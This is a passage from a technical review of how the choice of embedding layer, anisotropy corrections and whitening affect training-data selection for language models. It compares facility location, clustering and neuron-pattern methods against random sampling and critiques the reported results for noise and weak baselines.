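When a model is trained to produce embeddings, the training normally applies to the last layer, so that layer no longer serves only to predict tokens. The training is usually contrastive, which means it moves the vectors of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart. González-Márquez and colleagues trained MPNet, an encoder, this way on about 24,000 scientific abstracts. Its average score on a set of MTEB tasks rose from 38.9 to 51.8. Embedding quality increased towards the last layers, which had also changed most during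 training.

Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, a 28-layer model for text and images. Its score at finding document pages was 48.6 with embeddings from layer 4, 64.8 from layer 12, 60.7 from layer 16 and 80.1 from the last layer. In another test, the score varied by less than 0.8 points across layers, but that test always took the main embedding from the last layer and used earlier layers only for an additional comparison between individual tokens.

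Even for such models, the last layer isn't always best. With plain averaging, the contrastively trained encoders in *Reading Between the Layers* peaked in the first third of their layers in 92% of cases. González-Márquez and colleagues also used plain averaging but found the opposite, possibly because many of their tasks compare embeddings directly, while *Reading Between the Layers* trains a new classifier on each layer.

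How much an example's closest neighbours change from one layer to the next also matters for facility location. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) measured this in 31 models by dividing the number of neighbours that two adjacent layers share by the number that appear in either. If each layer lists ten neighbours and eight are the same, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. In six ordinary language models, the overlap was on average 0.12 higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third. Moving one layer up or down should therefore change the chosen subset less near the end of such a model than near the start.

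### Anisotropy

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two measures of anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions. One is the average cosine similarity of random pairs. The other is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors, which is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they are spread evenly across all directions. If all the vectors have length 1, the average cosine in a large pool is about the square of this ratio, so a ratio of 0.95 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.90.

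The average cosine between token vectors is often very high in language models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined five model families and found averages above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model, reaching 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. In four of the families, the average rose quickly after the first layers, stayed high, and fell sharply in the last two layers. Adjacent layers near the end of a model can therefore need quite different kernel settings.

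Pooling affects anisotropy too. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared embeddings of ten sentences on unrelated subjects. Their average cosine similarity was 0.9999 when the embedding was the final internal state of a Mamba model, and 0.453 when it was the average of the same model's token outputs.

High cosines make it hard to tell whether two texts are really alike. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), unrelated questions had average cosines above 0.90 in several Qwen-family models. A common correction uses this average, b, as the new zero:

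corrected similarity = (cos − b) / (1 − b)

With b = 0.90, a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5.

This correction alone would not change which examples facility location selects, because it shifts and rescales every entry in the similarity table equally. It could change the selection only if the user then replaces negative values with zero, which would treat every pair less similar than average as having nothing in common.

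A shared direction in the embeddings is more harmful when it changes which examples are closest to each other. Correcting the cosine similarities afterwards can't undo that, so the embeddings have to change.

### Whitening

Whitening removes the average vector and gives every direction the same spread. Let μ be the mean embedding of the pool and C its covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. C can be written as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each one. The whitened version of an embedding x is

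z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

The formula subtracts the mean, rotates the vectors so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Take a pool of four two-dimensional embeddings with mean (10, 10):

| | Original | Mean subtracted | Rotated | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (14, 12) | (4, 2) | (4.24, 1.41) | (1, 1) |
| B | (12, 14) | (2, 4) | (4.24, −1.41) | (1, −1) |
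| C | (6, 8) | (−4, −2) | (−4.24, −1.41) | (−1, −1) |
| D | (8, 6) | (−2, −4) | (−4.24, 1.41) | (−1, 1) |

After the rotation, the variances are 18 and 2, so the last step divides the first coordinate by 4.24 and the second by 1.41.

In the original vectors, A has cosine 0.998 with D and 0.988 with B, so D looks like its closest neighbour. Subtracting the mean changes these cosines to −0.8 with D and 0.8 with B, making B the closest. Rotation doesn't change the cosines. Rescaling makes both 0, because it gives the direction that separates A and B from C and D the same weight as the other direction.

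The average cosine over all six pairs falls from 0.98 to −0.33 when the mean is subtracted and doesn't change again, so it doesn't reflect the effect of rescaling. Other measures use the variances instead. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) divide the average variance by the standard deviation of the variances. This score is 1.25 here until the last step, when the variances become equal and the score becomes extremely large.

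Subtracting the mean affects an RBF kernel only if the user also scales the vectors to length 1, but whitening's rescaling step changes distances. In a large pool, the average squared distance between whitened embeddings is twice the number of dimensions, or 8,192 for 4,096-dimensional embeddings. At such distances, the small kernel widths that worked for Bhatt and colleagues would make almost every similarity zero.

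Whether whitening helps depends on what the directions represent. If the most variable direction reflects text format and a less variable one reflects the skill an example teaches, whitening gives the skill more influence. If a direction with little variance is mostly noise, whitening amplifies that noise. For example, dividing by a standard deviation of 0.01 makes it 100 times larger. When a pool has no more examples than dimensions, some directions have zero variance, and whitening them would mean dividing by zero. Users can drop those directions or add a small constant to every variance.

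Evenly spread vectors are not necessarily more useful, either. For the encoders in *Reading Between the Layers*, always choosing the layer with the lowest anisotropy scored 0.9 points lower than using the last layer.

### From embedding tests to training data

All of these layer studies test embeddings on tasks such as classification or retrieval. A layer that does well on those tasks may not be good for choosing training data.

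Many of the tests train a classifier on the embeddings, and a classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant directions, which a similarity kernel can't do. If a layer uses 10 dimensions to encode the skill an example teaches and 1,000 to encode its format, a classifier could find the skill easily, but the example's nearest neighbours would mostly be examples with the same format.

Retrieval tests compare vectors directly, but they measure a kind of similarity that may not matter for training. Two problems about unrelated subjects might teach the same reasoning step and still have embeddings that are far apart.

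One result suggests that the choice of embedding affects data selection. Ivison and colleagues compared the last-layer hidden states of Llama 2 7B with NV-Embed-v2, a trained embedding model that was then at the top of the MTEB ranking. When each was used to choose 10,000 examples from 200,000, the hidden states led to an average score of 46.4 and NV-Embed-v2 to 42.7. The comparison involved different models and used targeted selection, so it doesn't show which layer best represents a whole pool. Testing that would require varying the layer, selecting new subsets and training on them.

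## Experiments that change the layer

To test whether the layer matters, an experimenter has to select a subset using each layer's vectors, train a model on each subset and compare the results. Five studies have done some version of this. One used facility location to choose pretraining text for a small model. The other four selected fine-tuning data by clusters, by patterns of active neurons or by similarity to test questions.

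### Four layers of BERT

In 2023, Renduchintala and colleagues ran the facility-location test by pretraining a 12-layer version of BERT on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. They trained it on all the text for the first 80,000 steps, then on a sample of a quarter of the text until step 250,000, drawing a new sample every 25,000 steps. Each text's sampling probability depended on its facility-location gain, which they computed from the average of its token vectors at one layer.

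They repeated this with layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, and also tried TF-IDF, which needs no neural network. TF-IDF counts the words in a text and multiplies each count by a weight, typically log(n/d), where n is the number of texts in the pool and d is the number that contain the word. In a pool of 1,000 texts, a word that appears in 10 of them has weight 4.6, and one that appears in 500 has weight 0.7.

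The test was GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging grammar and recognising paraphrases. The scores are averages over the tasks after fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data, 250,000 steps | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Sampled using layer 3 | 81.03 |
| Sampled using layer 6 | 80.88 |
| Sampled using layer 9 | 81.57 |
| Sampled using layer 12 | 80.93 |
| Sampled using TF-IDF | 81.16 |
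| Sampled to favour texts with high loss | 81.25 |
| Random subset | 80.67 |
| All the text | 81.23 |

BERT scored 82.72 after training on all the text for a million steps.

The scores show no trend with depth. The best layer beat the worst by 0.69 points, close to its 0.90-point lead over the random subset. Layers 3, 6 and 12 were within 0.15 points of one another, at most 0.36 above random, and all below TF-IDF. On these numbers, using any of those three layers would have lost more than half of the best layer's gain over random.

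The main results are averages over 20 fine-tuning runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points. Fine-tuning noise therefore adds only about 0.1 points of uncertainty to each average, too little to explain the gap between layers. But Renduchintala and colleagues report no repeats of the pretraining, where both the sampling and the training involve chance.

Their other experiments, which varied the subset size and the number of blocks and apparently kept layer 9, give a rough idea of that noise. The seven resulting models scored between 81.10 and 81.37, with an average of 81.23. All seven beat layers 3, 6 and 12, so layer 9 probably has a small advantage. But layer 9's score in the layer comparison, 81.57, is the highest of the eight, and replacing it with the average of the other seven reduces layer 9's lead over the other three layers from 0.62 points to 0.28. That average is also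 level with the scores for TF-IDF and for training on all the text for the same number of steps.

In this method, the layer affects both which texts look alike and how far the sample departs from a random one. The gains in a block of M texts add up to M, because once all of them have been chosen, every text represents itself with similarity 1. If the average cosine is 0.95, the first choice accounts for about 95% of that total, and the remaining texts have an average gain of about 0.05. Their sampling weight, 1 + g + g²/2, is then close to 1 for most of them, so the sample is nearly random. At a layer with an average cosine of 0.3, the remaining gains could average up to 0.7, so the weights can differ much more. Some of the differences between layers could therefore come from anisotropy alone.

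The results also don't carry over to ordinary greedy selection. When Renduchintala and colleagues trained on the texts ranked highest in the greedy order, instead of sampling, the score fell to 80.5, slightly below the random subset's score. They describe the random baseline as a single sampled subset. If it stayed fixed while the other runs used new samples every 25,000 steps, those runs used more varied text, which may account for part of their advantage. Training on all the text scored 0.56 points higher than training on the random subset for the same number of steps, which suggests that variety helped.

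CoLA, a task in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, accounts for 0.38 points of the 0.90-point gain over random selection. The gain on CoLA was 3.4 points, compared with less than 2 on every other task.

BERT is also an encoder that learns by filling in missing words, so the layer that works best in BERT is weak evidence about which layer works best in decoder-only models. Renduchintala and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 and found that it beat ordinary pretraining at the same number of steps, but they compared layers only in BERT.

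### Middle or last layer for clustering

Pandia and colleagues compared two layers in a test of their clustering method. The method sorts the pool into as many clusters as there are examples to select, then draws one example at random from each cluster. When the subset is 10% of the pool, clusters contain ten examples on average.

Pandia and colleagues ran this test with the middle layer and the last layer of two models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The pools were three multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations and common sense. The last layer gave higher average accuracy with both models. They show the size of the difference only in a chart and don't state how many runs they used.

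The embedding tests by Skean and colleagues would suggest the opposite, since intermediate layers did better in them. The difference may be due to the kind of pool. Examples within a single multiple-choice dataset all have much the same format, so using a layer that groups examples by format does little harm. It could do more harm in a mixed instruction-tuning pool.

The random draw within each cluster also limits the layer's effect. If two layers produce roughly the same clusters, the subsets will be equally representative on average, even when they share few examples. Facility location picks a particular example to represent each region, so changing the layer could affect it more.

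### Patterns of active neurons

The most detailed comparison of single layers uses neuron activations instead of hidden states. The feed-forward component of each layer contains thousands of units called neurons, and each produces a number for every token. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADS*, select instructions according to which neurons are strongly active:

1. For each token and layer, list the neurons whose value exceeds 1, from strongest to weakest. Only about 0.3% of values are that high. The list is called a tag. One tag, for example, consists of a single neuron and appears in instructions about fractions and equations.
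2. Combine each tag with its highest value, rounded to one decimal place, to form a pattern.
3. Discard the tags that occur in few instructions.
4. For each remaining pattern, add the instruction that contains it and has the most distinct tags overall.

This is a form of coverage, since every remaining pattern appears somewhere in the subset. Unlike greedy selection, the method doesn't check whether an instruction it has already chosen contains the next pattern. The user also can't set the subset's size directly, only adjust it by changing the cutoff for rare tags.

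Bai and colleagues used activations from Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, to select 15% of Alpaca-GPT4, a pool of 52,002 instructions with responses by GPT-4. They then trained Llama 2 7B on the selected data and tested it on six benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (164 programming problems), and tests of common sense, truthfulness and school science. All these models date from 2023 or 2024.

They report the average relative improvement over training on the full pool. A rise from 15.61 to 18.05 on HumanEval counts as 15.6%, while the same 2.44-point rise from a score of 81 on another benchmark counts as 3%. The table also gives the plain average of the six scores.

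| Layers used | Relative improvement | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.70% | 45.80 |
| 7 | 0.72% | 46.39 |
| 9 | 2.22% | 46.22 |
| 16 | 0.88% | 46.47 |
| 21 | 1.64% | 46.25 |
| 28 | 2.55% | 46.49 |
| 2, 9 | 0.80% | 45.85 |
| 2, 9, 16 | 4.91% | 46.77 |
| 2, 9, 16, 21 | 2.50% | 46.48 |
| 2, 9, 16, 28 | 2.41% | 46.46 |
| 2, 9, 16, 21, 28 | 5.10% | 46.76 |
| 2, 7, 16, 21, 28 | 2.71% | 46.43 |
| 2, 7, 9, 16, 21, 28 | 1.70% | 46.33 |
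| All 28 | 4.12% | 46.79 |
| Random, same instruction lengths | 2.28% | 46.47 |
| Full pool | 0 | 45.36 |

The last layer is the best single layer on both measures, but adding layers sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. The improvement with three layers is 4.91%. Adding layer 21 lowers it to 2.50%, and then adding layer 28 raises it to 5.10%. Bai and colleagues suggest that layer 21 helps only when combined with layer 28.

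Noise is a simpler explanation. HumanEval accounts for 2.2 of the 2.4 percentage points lost when layer 21 is added. Its score fell from 19.15 to 17.07, the equivalent of three or four problems out of 164. If each problem were an independent draw, a score near 18% would have a standard error of about three points. The rise with layer 28 comes mostly from a 2.3-point gain on GSM8K. Bai and colleagues report no repeated runs or random seeds, so readers can't tell how much scores vary between runs of the same configuration.

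Replacing layers with nearby ones also had surprisingly large effects. The main method uses five layers where the share of strongly active neurons peaks. Bai and colleagues compared these with five evenly spaced layers (1, 8, 15, 22 and 28). Four of the evenly spaced layers are next to a layer in the original set and the fifth is the same, yet the improvement fell by about a third, from 5.17% to 3.59%. Replacing layer 9 with layer 7 cut the improvement from 5.10% to 2.71%. Adjacent layers usually contain similar information, so changes this large are hard to attribute to differences in that information.

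The ranking also depends on the choice of average. With the plain average, using all 28 layers is slightly better than using the five selected ones, and layer 16 moves from fourth to second among the single layers.

Instead of a simple random baseline, the study includes a random subset with the same distribution of instruction lengths as the selected one, because the method favours long instructions. The method's selections average 29 tokens, compared with 17 and 14 for two competing methods. This random subset improved on the full pool by 2.28%, more than any single layer except the last, which beat it by only 0.27 percentage points. The five-layer version did better, but its advantage in the plain average is 0.3 points, apparently from one run of each. With a different pool, the 70,000 instructions of WizardLM, the five-layer version improved on the full pool by only 0.29% when choosing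 15% of it and 0.76% when choosing 10%.

Bai and colleagues also replaced the neuron activations with each layer's hidden states, and the improvement fell from 5.10% to 0.93%. They conclude that activations represent the data better. However, they had chosen the threshold of 1 by studying neuron activations. If they kept it for hidden states, which have a different scale, the threshold itself may have produced poor tags.

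### Joining several layers

Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, avoid choosing a single layer by joining vectors from many layers. They use the joined vectors for targeted selection, cycling through the test examples and selecting a training example from the pool for each in turn. They use only eight test examples for GSM8K, so with a budget of 70,000 they select 8,750 training examples for each.

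Their first method uses the last 18 of the 36 layers of Qwen3 8B. It uses a random projection, as TAGCOS does for gradients, to shorten each layer's hidden state from 4,096 entries to about 227. It then joins the 18 short vectors end to end into one vector with about as many entries as one original hidden state.

The formula includes no step that brings the layers to a common length, so they don't count equally. If the vectors at layer l have length r_l, the cosine between two joined vectors is approximately

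cos = Σ r_l² cos_l / Σ r_l²

where cos_l is the cosine at layer l. A layer whose vectors are twice as long as another's has four times the weight. Since hidden states usually grow with depth, the final layers probably dominate.

The second method uses only the last layer of Llama 2 7B but whitens it. Shu and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance from 500,000 examples and keep the 512 or 1,024 directions with the most variance.

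They tested both methods on the roughly 2 million examples used to fine-tune Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model from 2025. The next table gives the average score over GSM8K, MMLU, BBH and MBPP (a set of short Python programming tasks). Each score is the mean of five runs.

| Selection | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| Last layer, Llama 2 7B | 82.60 | 82.28 |
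| Last 18 layers joined, Qwen3 8B | 83.26 | 83.31 |
| Last layer whitened, 512 directions | 83.27 | 82.00 |
| Last layer whitened, 1,024 directions | 82.97 | 83.16 |
| Last layer whitened, better width for each benchmark | 83.96 | 83.86 |
| Full pool | 83.25 | 83.25 |

Selecting data with the last layer alone did no better than random selection, even though the selection was targeted using examples of the test. Using the joined layers scored 0.66 points higher than the last layer alone with 70,000 examples and 1.03 points higher with 100,000.

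Shu and colleagues report 83.96 and 83.86 for whitening, but they chose the better of the two widths separately for each benchmark after seeing the scores. With one width for all benchmarks, whitening does about as well as the joined layers or worse. At 100,000 examples, the version with 512 directions falls below random selection because its BBH score is 72.63, compared with 80.10 for 1,024 directions. A gap of more than seven points between two versions of the same method suggests that some results are unstable. Shu and colleagues mention noticeable fluctuations in training but report no standard errors.

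The comparison of the joined layers with the last layer also changes the model that supplies the vectors, though that may not matter much. In a separate test on GSM8K, using the last layer of four different models gave scores between 87.44 and 87.69. Replacing every entry of the pool embeddings with its sign (1 or −1) also had little effect, changing the score from 87.64 to 87.72.

Other experiments varied the number of layers, always counting back from the last. With the two Qwen models, GSM8K scores were highest when the method joined half the layers, but joining layers helped less with the two Llama models. When Shu and colleagues averaged the layers instead and trained the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, scores for 1 to 36 layers ranged from 76.22 to 77.52 with no clear trend.

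They also tried using only middle layers and report that the model then couldn't be trained successfully. They give no scores or explanation for this result, which is surprising because models train without difficulty on random subsets. Using the middle layers may have produced a very unusual selection. Using layers at regular intervals worked as long as they included the last layer.

Joined layers also did better than the last layer when Qwen2.5 7B was trained on 40,000 examples from Tulu 3. Random selection averaged 67.64, the last layer 67.65 and four joined layers 69.73. Most of that gain came from MMLU, where the joined layers scored 7 points more than the last layer. A subset this small is unlikely to teach so much general knowledge, so the difference may come from how reliably the models gave answers in the expected format. Choosing the longest responses averaged 73.62, far more than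 any of the embeddings, although the same rule had done much worse than random selection with Ling-mini-2.0.

### Combining layers on separate devices

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, combine all the layers of a model instead of the last few. They study federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without revealing their data to one another.

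The first experiment tested whether any one layer was best. It used a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model to sort Dolly-15K, a set of instructions in eight categories, into eight clusters at each layer. No layer scored best on both measures of cluster quality, and the last layer wasn't reliably the best.

For each example, FedHDS joins the last token's hidden states from every layer into one vector. It reduces this vector to two numbers with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep close neighbours close. Each device clusters its own examples and sends the cluster centres to a server. The server clusters these centres to find groups that several devices share. Each device then trains on one example from each of its clusters that the server has kept.

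Comparing two reduced versions of the method comes close to testing the effect of the layer. Both leave out the server's step, but one uses the last layer and the other apparently keeps the combined layers. The Rouge-L scores below, averaged over four random seeds, measure how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. α describes how evenly the kinds of instruction are spread across devices.

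| Data and model | Last layer | All layers | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions, DataJuicer 1.3B | 25.45 | 24.48 | 26.20 |
| Natural Instructions, LLaMA 3B | 28.77 | 32.27 | 31.23 |
| Dolly-15K, α = 0.5, DataJuicer 1.3B | 31.82 | 32.52 | 32.59 |
| Dolly-15K, α = 0.5, LLaMA 3B | 33.66 | 34.11 | 33.82 |
| Dolly-15K, α = 5, DataJuicer 1.3B | 32.12 | 32.79 | 32.24 |
| Dolly-15K, α = 5, LLaMA 3B | 33.81 | 33.98 | 34.29 |

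Combining the layers helped in five of six settings. The gain was 3.5 points in one and no more than 0.7 in the other four, while most of the standard deviations were between 0.5 and 1.9. Changing the vectors also changed the number of clusters, so the two versions trained on different amounts of data. In the last row, where the amounts were nearly equal, the difference was only 0.17.

Random selection beat the last-layer version in all six settings and the combined version in three. Qin and colleagues tuned the size of the random subset for the best score, which makes it a strong baseline. The full method beat random selection in every setting, but it also includes the server's step, so that result can't show whether combining layers helps.

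Another version of the experiment used vectors from GPT-2, a much smaller model than either of the two being trained. The score changed by less than a point in every setting, and by 0.2 points on average. Replacing the model that supplied the vectors thus made less difference than changing the layer did in most of the comparisons above, which is another reason to suspect that those comparisons are quite noisy.

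### Changing the layer is a small change of representation

Du and colleagues found that the representation affects which examples are chosen more than the algorithm does, but they didn't compare layers. They compared hidden states, all from the last layer, with gradients and with records of the model's predictions or losses during training. These are much larger changes than switching layers. Facility location wasn't among the six selection methods they studied.

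Their theoretical analysis shows how these representations differ. It considers a classifier that assigns one of two labels, using a weight vector w on the last hidden state. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, the sensitivity of each example's loss to a small change in the hidden state is

(1 − p)‖w‖

An example with p = 0.5 is therefore 50 times as sensitive as one with p = 0.99. A selection method that compares losses can make fine distinctions among examples the model is unsure about and ignore differences among those it already gets right. A method that uses distances between hidden states treats both kinds alike. Unlike hidden states and losses, gradients also depend on whether two examples have the same label.

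Reading a different layer changes the features in the vector but adds no information about how well the model predicts the answer. In instruction tuning, an embedding of the whole example includes the response, unlike the classifier's hidden state, which doesn't include the answer. But the embedding still doesn't include the model's error on that response. The large effect that Du and colleagues found therefore isn't evidence that layers differ by a similar amount.

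### The missing experiment

The next table sets out the five tests.

| Study | Selection objective | Model supplying vectors | Layers tried | Best | Size of effect | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renduchintala and colleagues | Facility location, then sampling | BERT | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 9 | 0.54 points over the next-best layer | 20 fine-tuning runs; no repeated pretraining reported |
| Pandia and colleagues | One example per cluster | Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B | Middle, last | Last | Shown only in a chart | Not stated for this test |
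| Bai and colleagues | Coverage of neuron patterns | Llama 3.2 3B | Six single layers, nine combinations | 28 alone; 2, 9, 16, 21 and 28 together | 2.55% and 5.10% over the full pool; 2.28% for length-matched random | None reported |
| Shu and colleagues | Similarity to test examples | Llama 2 7B, Qwen3 8B | Last; last 18 joined | Last 18 joined | 0.66 to 1.03 points over the last layer | Five runs |
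| Qin and colleagues | One example per cluster on each device | DataJuicer 1.3B, LLaMA 3B | Last; all combined | All combined, in five of six settings | −0.97 to 3.50 points | Four seeds |

None of these tests applies facility location to instruction tuning. The BERT experiment uses facility location, but with a different kind of model and training. Pandia, Bai and Qin and their colleagues chose fine-tuning data to represent a pool, but with other objectives. The results of Shu and colleagues are the least relevant, because their method selects examples close to a few test questions, regardless of whether the subset represents the pool.

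A direct test would use one pool, one recent decoder-only model and one pooling rule, and change only the layer. A single pass through the model produces the hidden states of every layer, so collecting the vectors would take little extra compute. Storing vectors of 4,096 numbers for 100,000 examples would take 1.6 GB per layer. With an RBF kernel, the experimenter would have to set the width separately for each layer, since a fixed width would change the kernel along with the layer.

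An experiment could first measure, before any training, how many examples the subsets selected using two different layers share. Two random subsets of 10,000 from a pool of 100,000 share about 1,000 examples on average. If the subsets from the two layers share 9,000, there is little reason to expect different models. A small overlap would be harder to interpret, because greedy selection often has to choose between near-copies with almost the same gain. It would need to be compared with the overlap between two selections from the same layer, for example after adding a little noise to the vectors.

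The next step would be to train several times on each layer's subset and on each of several random subsets. This could take many runs, because the random baseline of Bhatt and colleagues implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for single runs on one reasoning benchmark. A difference of 0.7 points between two layers would then equal two standard errors only after about 24 runs per layer, or 192 runs for eight layers. Averaging over many benchmarks would reduce the number, provided their errors are not strongly correlated. The experimenter should also choose the best layer on one group of benchmarks and report its score on another, because the highest of eight noisy scores will usually overstate how good that layer is.

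## Facility location compared with random sampling

Several groups have run facility location on a single embedding and compared the results with random subsets, but nobody has varied the layer while selecting instruction-tuning data this way. Most of the groups also used something else, such as a quality score, that could explain a gain over random sampling. Bhatt and colleagues ran the most direct test, because only the selection method differed between their subsets.

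### The most direct test

The pool was a sample of 99,000 prompts from FLAN V2, which combines several older instruction datasets with reasoning, dialogue and programming examples. Bhatt and colleagues embedded each prompt, without its response, as its last hidden state in Llama 2 7B. They chose 20,000, 30,000 or 45,000 prompts, looked up the responses, and trained the same model on them using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Before training, the model scored 37.58 on MMLU and 37.66 on BBH. The table gives the scores after training, with standard errors.

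| Selection | MMLU, 20,000 | MMLU, 30,000 | MMLU, 45,000 | BBH, 20,000 | BBH, 30,000 | BBH, 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.33 ± 0.32 | 44.91 ± 0.50 | 45.99 ± 0.37 | 38.95 ± 0.48 | 39.42 ± 0.56 | 39.44 ± 0.52 |
| Facility location, RBF kernel | 45.08 ± 0.33 | 47.12 ± 0.35 | 47.63 ± 0.24 | 38.33 ± 0.27 | 41.12 ± 0.71 | 41.30 ± 0.60 |
| Facility location, clipped cosine | 43.77 ± 0.23 | 45.89 ± 0.50 | 47.01 ± 0.37 | 38.25 ± 0.35 | 39.82 ± 0.25 | 40.46 ± 1.03 |
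| k-centre | 43.77 ± 0.47 | 46.14 ± 0.12 | 46.27 ± 0.14 | 37.44 ± 0.60 | 38.35 ± 0.63 | 38.60 ± 0.39 |

With 45,000 prompts, facility location with the RBF kernel beat random selection by 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.9 on BBH. The gains with 30,000 were similar. With 20,000, facility location scored 0.8 points higher than random selection on MMLU and 0.6 lower on BBH, and both differences were under two standard errors. One possible reason is that the kernel width, which was the same at every budget, was too narrow for the smallest.

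Clipped cosine scored below random selection on both benchmarks with 20,000 prompts and about one point above it with 45,000.

k-centre scored below random selection on BBH at every budget, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. On MMLU it was 0.6 points worse, 1.2 better and 0.3 better as the budget grew. It used the same hidden states as facility location but scored 2.7 points lower on BBH with 45,000 prompts. The embedding can't explain that gap, while a preference for outliers could.

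Bhatt and colleagues also tried choosing the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write. One of these methods, min-margin, finds the token in the model's own answer where the two most likely choices have the closest probabilities. It scored 45.31 on MMLU and 39.66 on BBH with 45,000 prompts, close to random selection. They then combined it with facility location by maximising

f(S) + log(1 + sum over x in S of u(x))

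where u(x) is the uncertainty of prompt x. The combination scored 46.26 on MMLU and 40.71 on BBH, between the two methods and below facility location alone.

The 1.4-point drop in the MMLU score is surprisingly large for such a small change to the objective. If u(x) lies between 0 and 1, the logarithm can't exceed 10.7 for 45,000 prompts, while the facility-location score is at least 45,000 because every chosen prompt represents itself. The uncertainty term should therefore mostly affect the choice between prompts with nearly equal gains. The drop suggests that subsets with almost the same facility-location score can produce noticeably different models.

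Another test used GPT-4 Turbo to compare models trained on 45,000 selected prompts with a model trained on 90,000 random ones. The models answered 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers. Several selection methods matched or beat the larger random set, and facility location with the RBF kernel did best. The error bars cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs.

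### Did selection halve the cost of annotation?

The model trained on 90,000 random prompts scored 47.76 on MMLU and 40.49 on BBH. A model trained on 45,000 prompts chosen by facility location scored 47.63 and 41.30. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that selection saves about 50% of the annotation cost. If each expert answer cost $100, writing 45,000 fewer answers would save $4.5 million.

The estimated saving depends heavily on the benchmark and the budget. On BBH, going from 20,000 to 90,000 random prompts adds only 1.5 points, so an error of half a point in one score could change the estimate by tens of thousands of prompts. The same method of estimation would give a saving of two thirds on BBH for the 30,000-prompt subset, which also beat 90,000 random prompts, but no saving for the 20,000-prompt subset.

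The standard errors also measure different things. The random scores average six different subsets, while the error for facility location comes from three training runs on one subset, so it leaves out variation from the choice of prompts. With 45,000 prompts, the MMLU scores of single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for random selection and 0.4 for facility location. If training noise is the same for both, the choice of subset adds a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, though this is a rough estimate from very few runs.

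If the facility-location subset's score varies by chance about as much as a random subset's, its 1.6-point lead on MMLU is about 1.8 standard errors instead of 3.7. The 3.7 figure is the relevant one for whether this particular subset is better than an average random one, and the 1.8 figure for whether facility location would also win on another pool of the same kind.

Results for the uncertainty methods also suggest that chance differences between subsets affect the scores. Choosing the prompts with the lowest-probability answers gave BBH scores of 40.33, 38.28 and 41.04 as the budget grew, even though each larger subset contains the smaller one. Bhatt and colleagues attribute such irregular results to redundant prompts. Redundancy could explain why a score stops rising, but not why it falls by two points and then rises by nearly three.

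The gain probably doesn't come from tuning the kernel. All four kernel widths in the sweep described earlier beat the random average, and the main comparison didn't use the best one. A user who didn't tune anything would get the smaller gains of clipped cosine.

The experiment tested only one 2023 model on one pool, and BBH scores came from a random fifth of the benchmark's questions. The budgets were large, between 20% and 45% of the pool, whereas many later studies select 5% or less.

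### Later tests of facility location alone

Two 2026 studies described earlier tested facility location without a quality score. It beat random selection by 0.1 to 2.2 points in Tang and colleagues' mathematics experiments and by about half a point in Shen and colleagues' test of CRAIG.

*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compared facility location with k-centre, k-means and random selection, choosing 10,000 examples from three combined conversation datasets. Each method was run at least three times with Llama 3 8B and twice with Qwen2.5 7B, and GPT-4 judged the models' answers. Facility location performed strongly with Llama, but k-means performed best with that model and k-centre performed best with Qwen.

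K-centre did well in the experiment by Yang and colleagues but had poor BBH scores in the one by Bhatt and colleagues. Yang and colleagues had first removed anomalous examples from the pool, which probably helped k-centre because it tends to select them. They also measured the facility-location score of all 53 subsets used with Llama. The score was often low for subsets that k-centre had chosen, even though models trained on them did well, so a higher facility-location score doesn't reliably mean a better model.

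### Adding a quality score

A subset can represent a pool well and still contain poor responses. QDIT, the method that Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, proposed, addresses this by adding the example with the largest value of

(1 − α) × facility-location gain + α × quality

at each step. With α = 1 it simply takes the examples with the highest quality scores, and with α = 0 it is ordinary facility location. The main experiments used 0.7 or 0.9. The same α can have different effects in different pools, because the facility-location gain is a sum over the whole pool and the quality score isn't. Unless the user divides the gain by n, it will usually count for more in a larger pool.

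Bukharin and colleagues embedded only the instructions, using the sentence-embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, and compared them by cosine similarity. To rate the quality of examples, they used ChatGPT for one pool and a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, for the other four. They selected 1,000 to 10,000 examples from pools of 15,000 to 1.3 million, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model from the first version of LLaMA.

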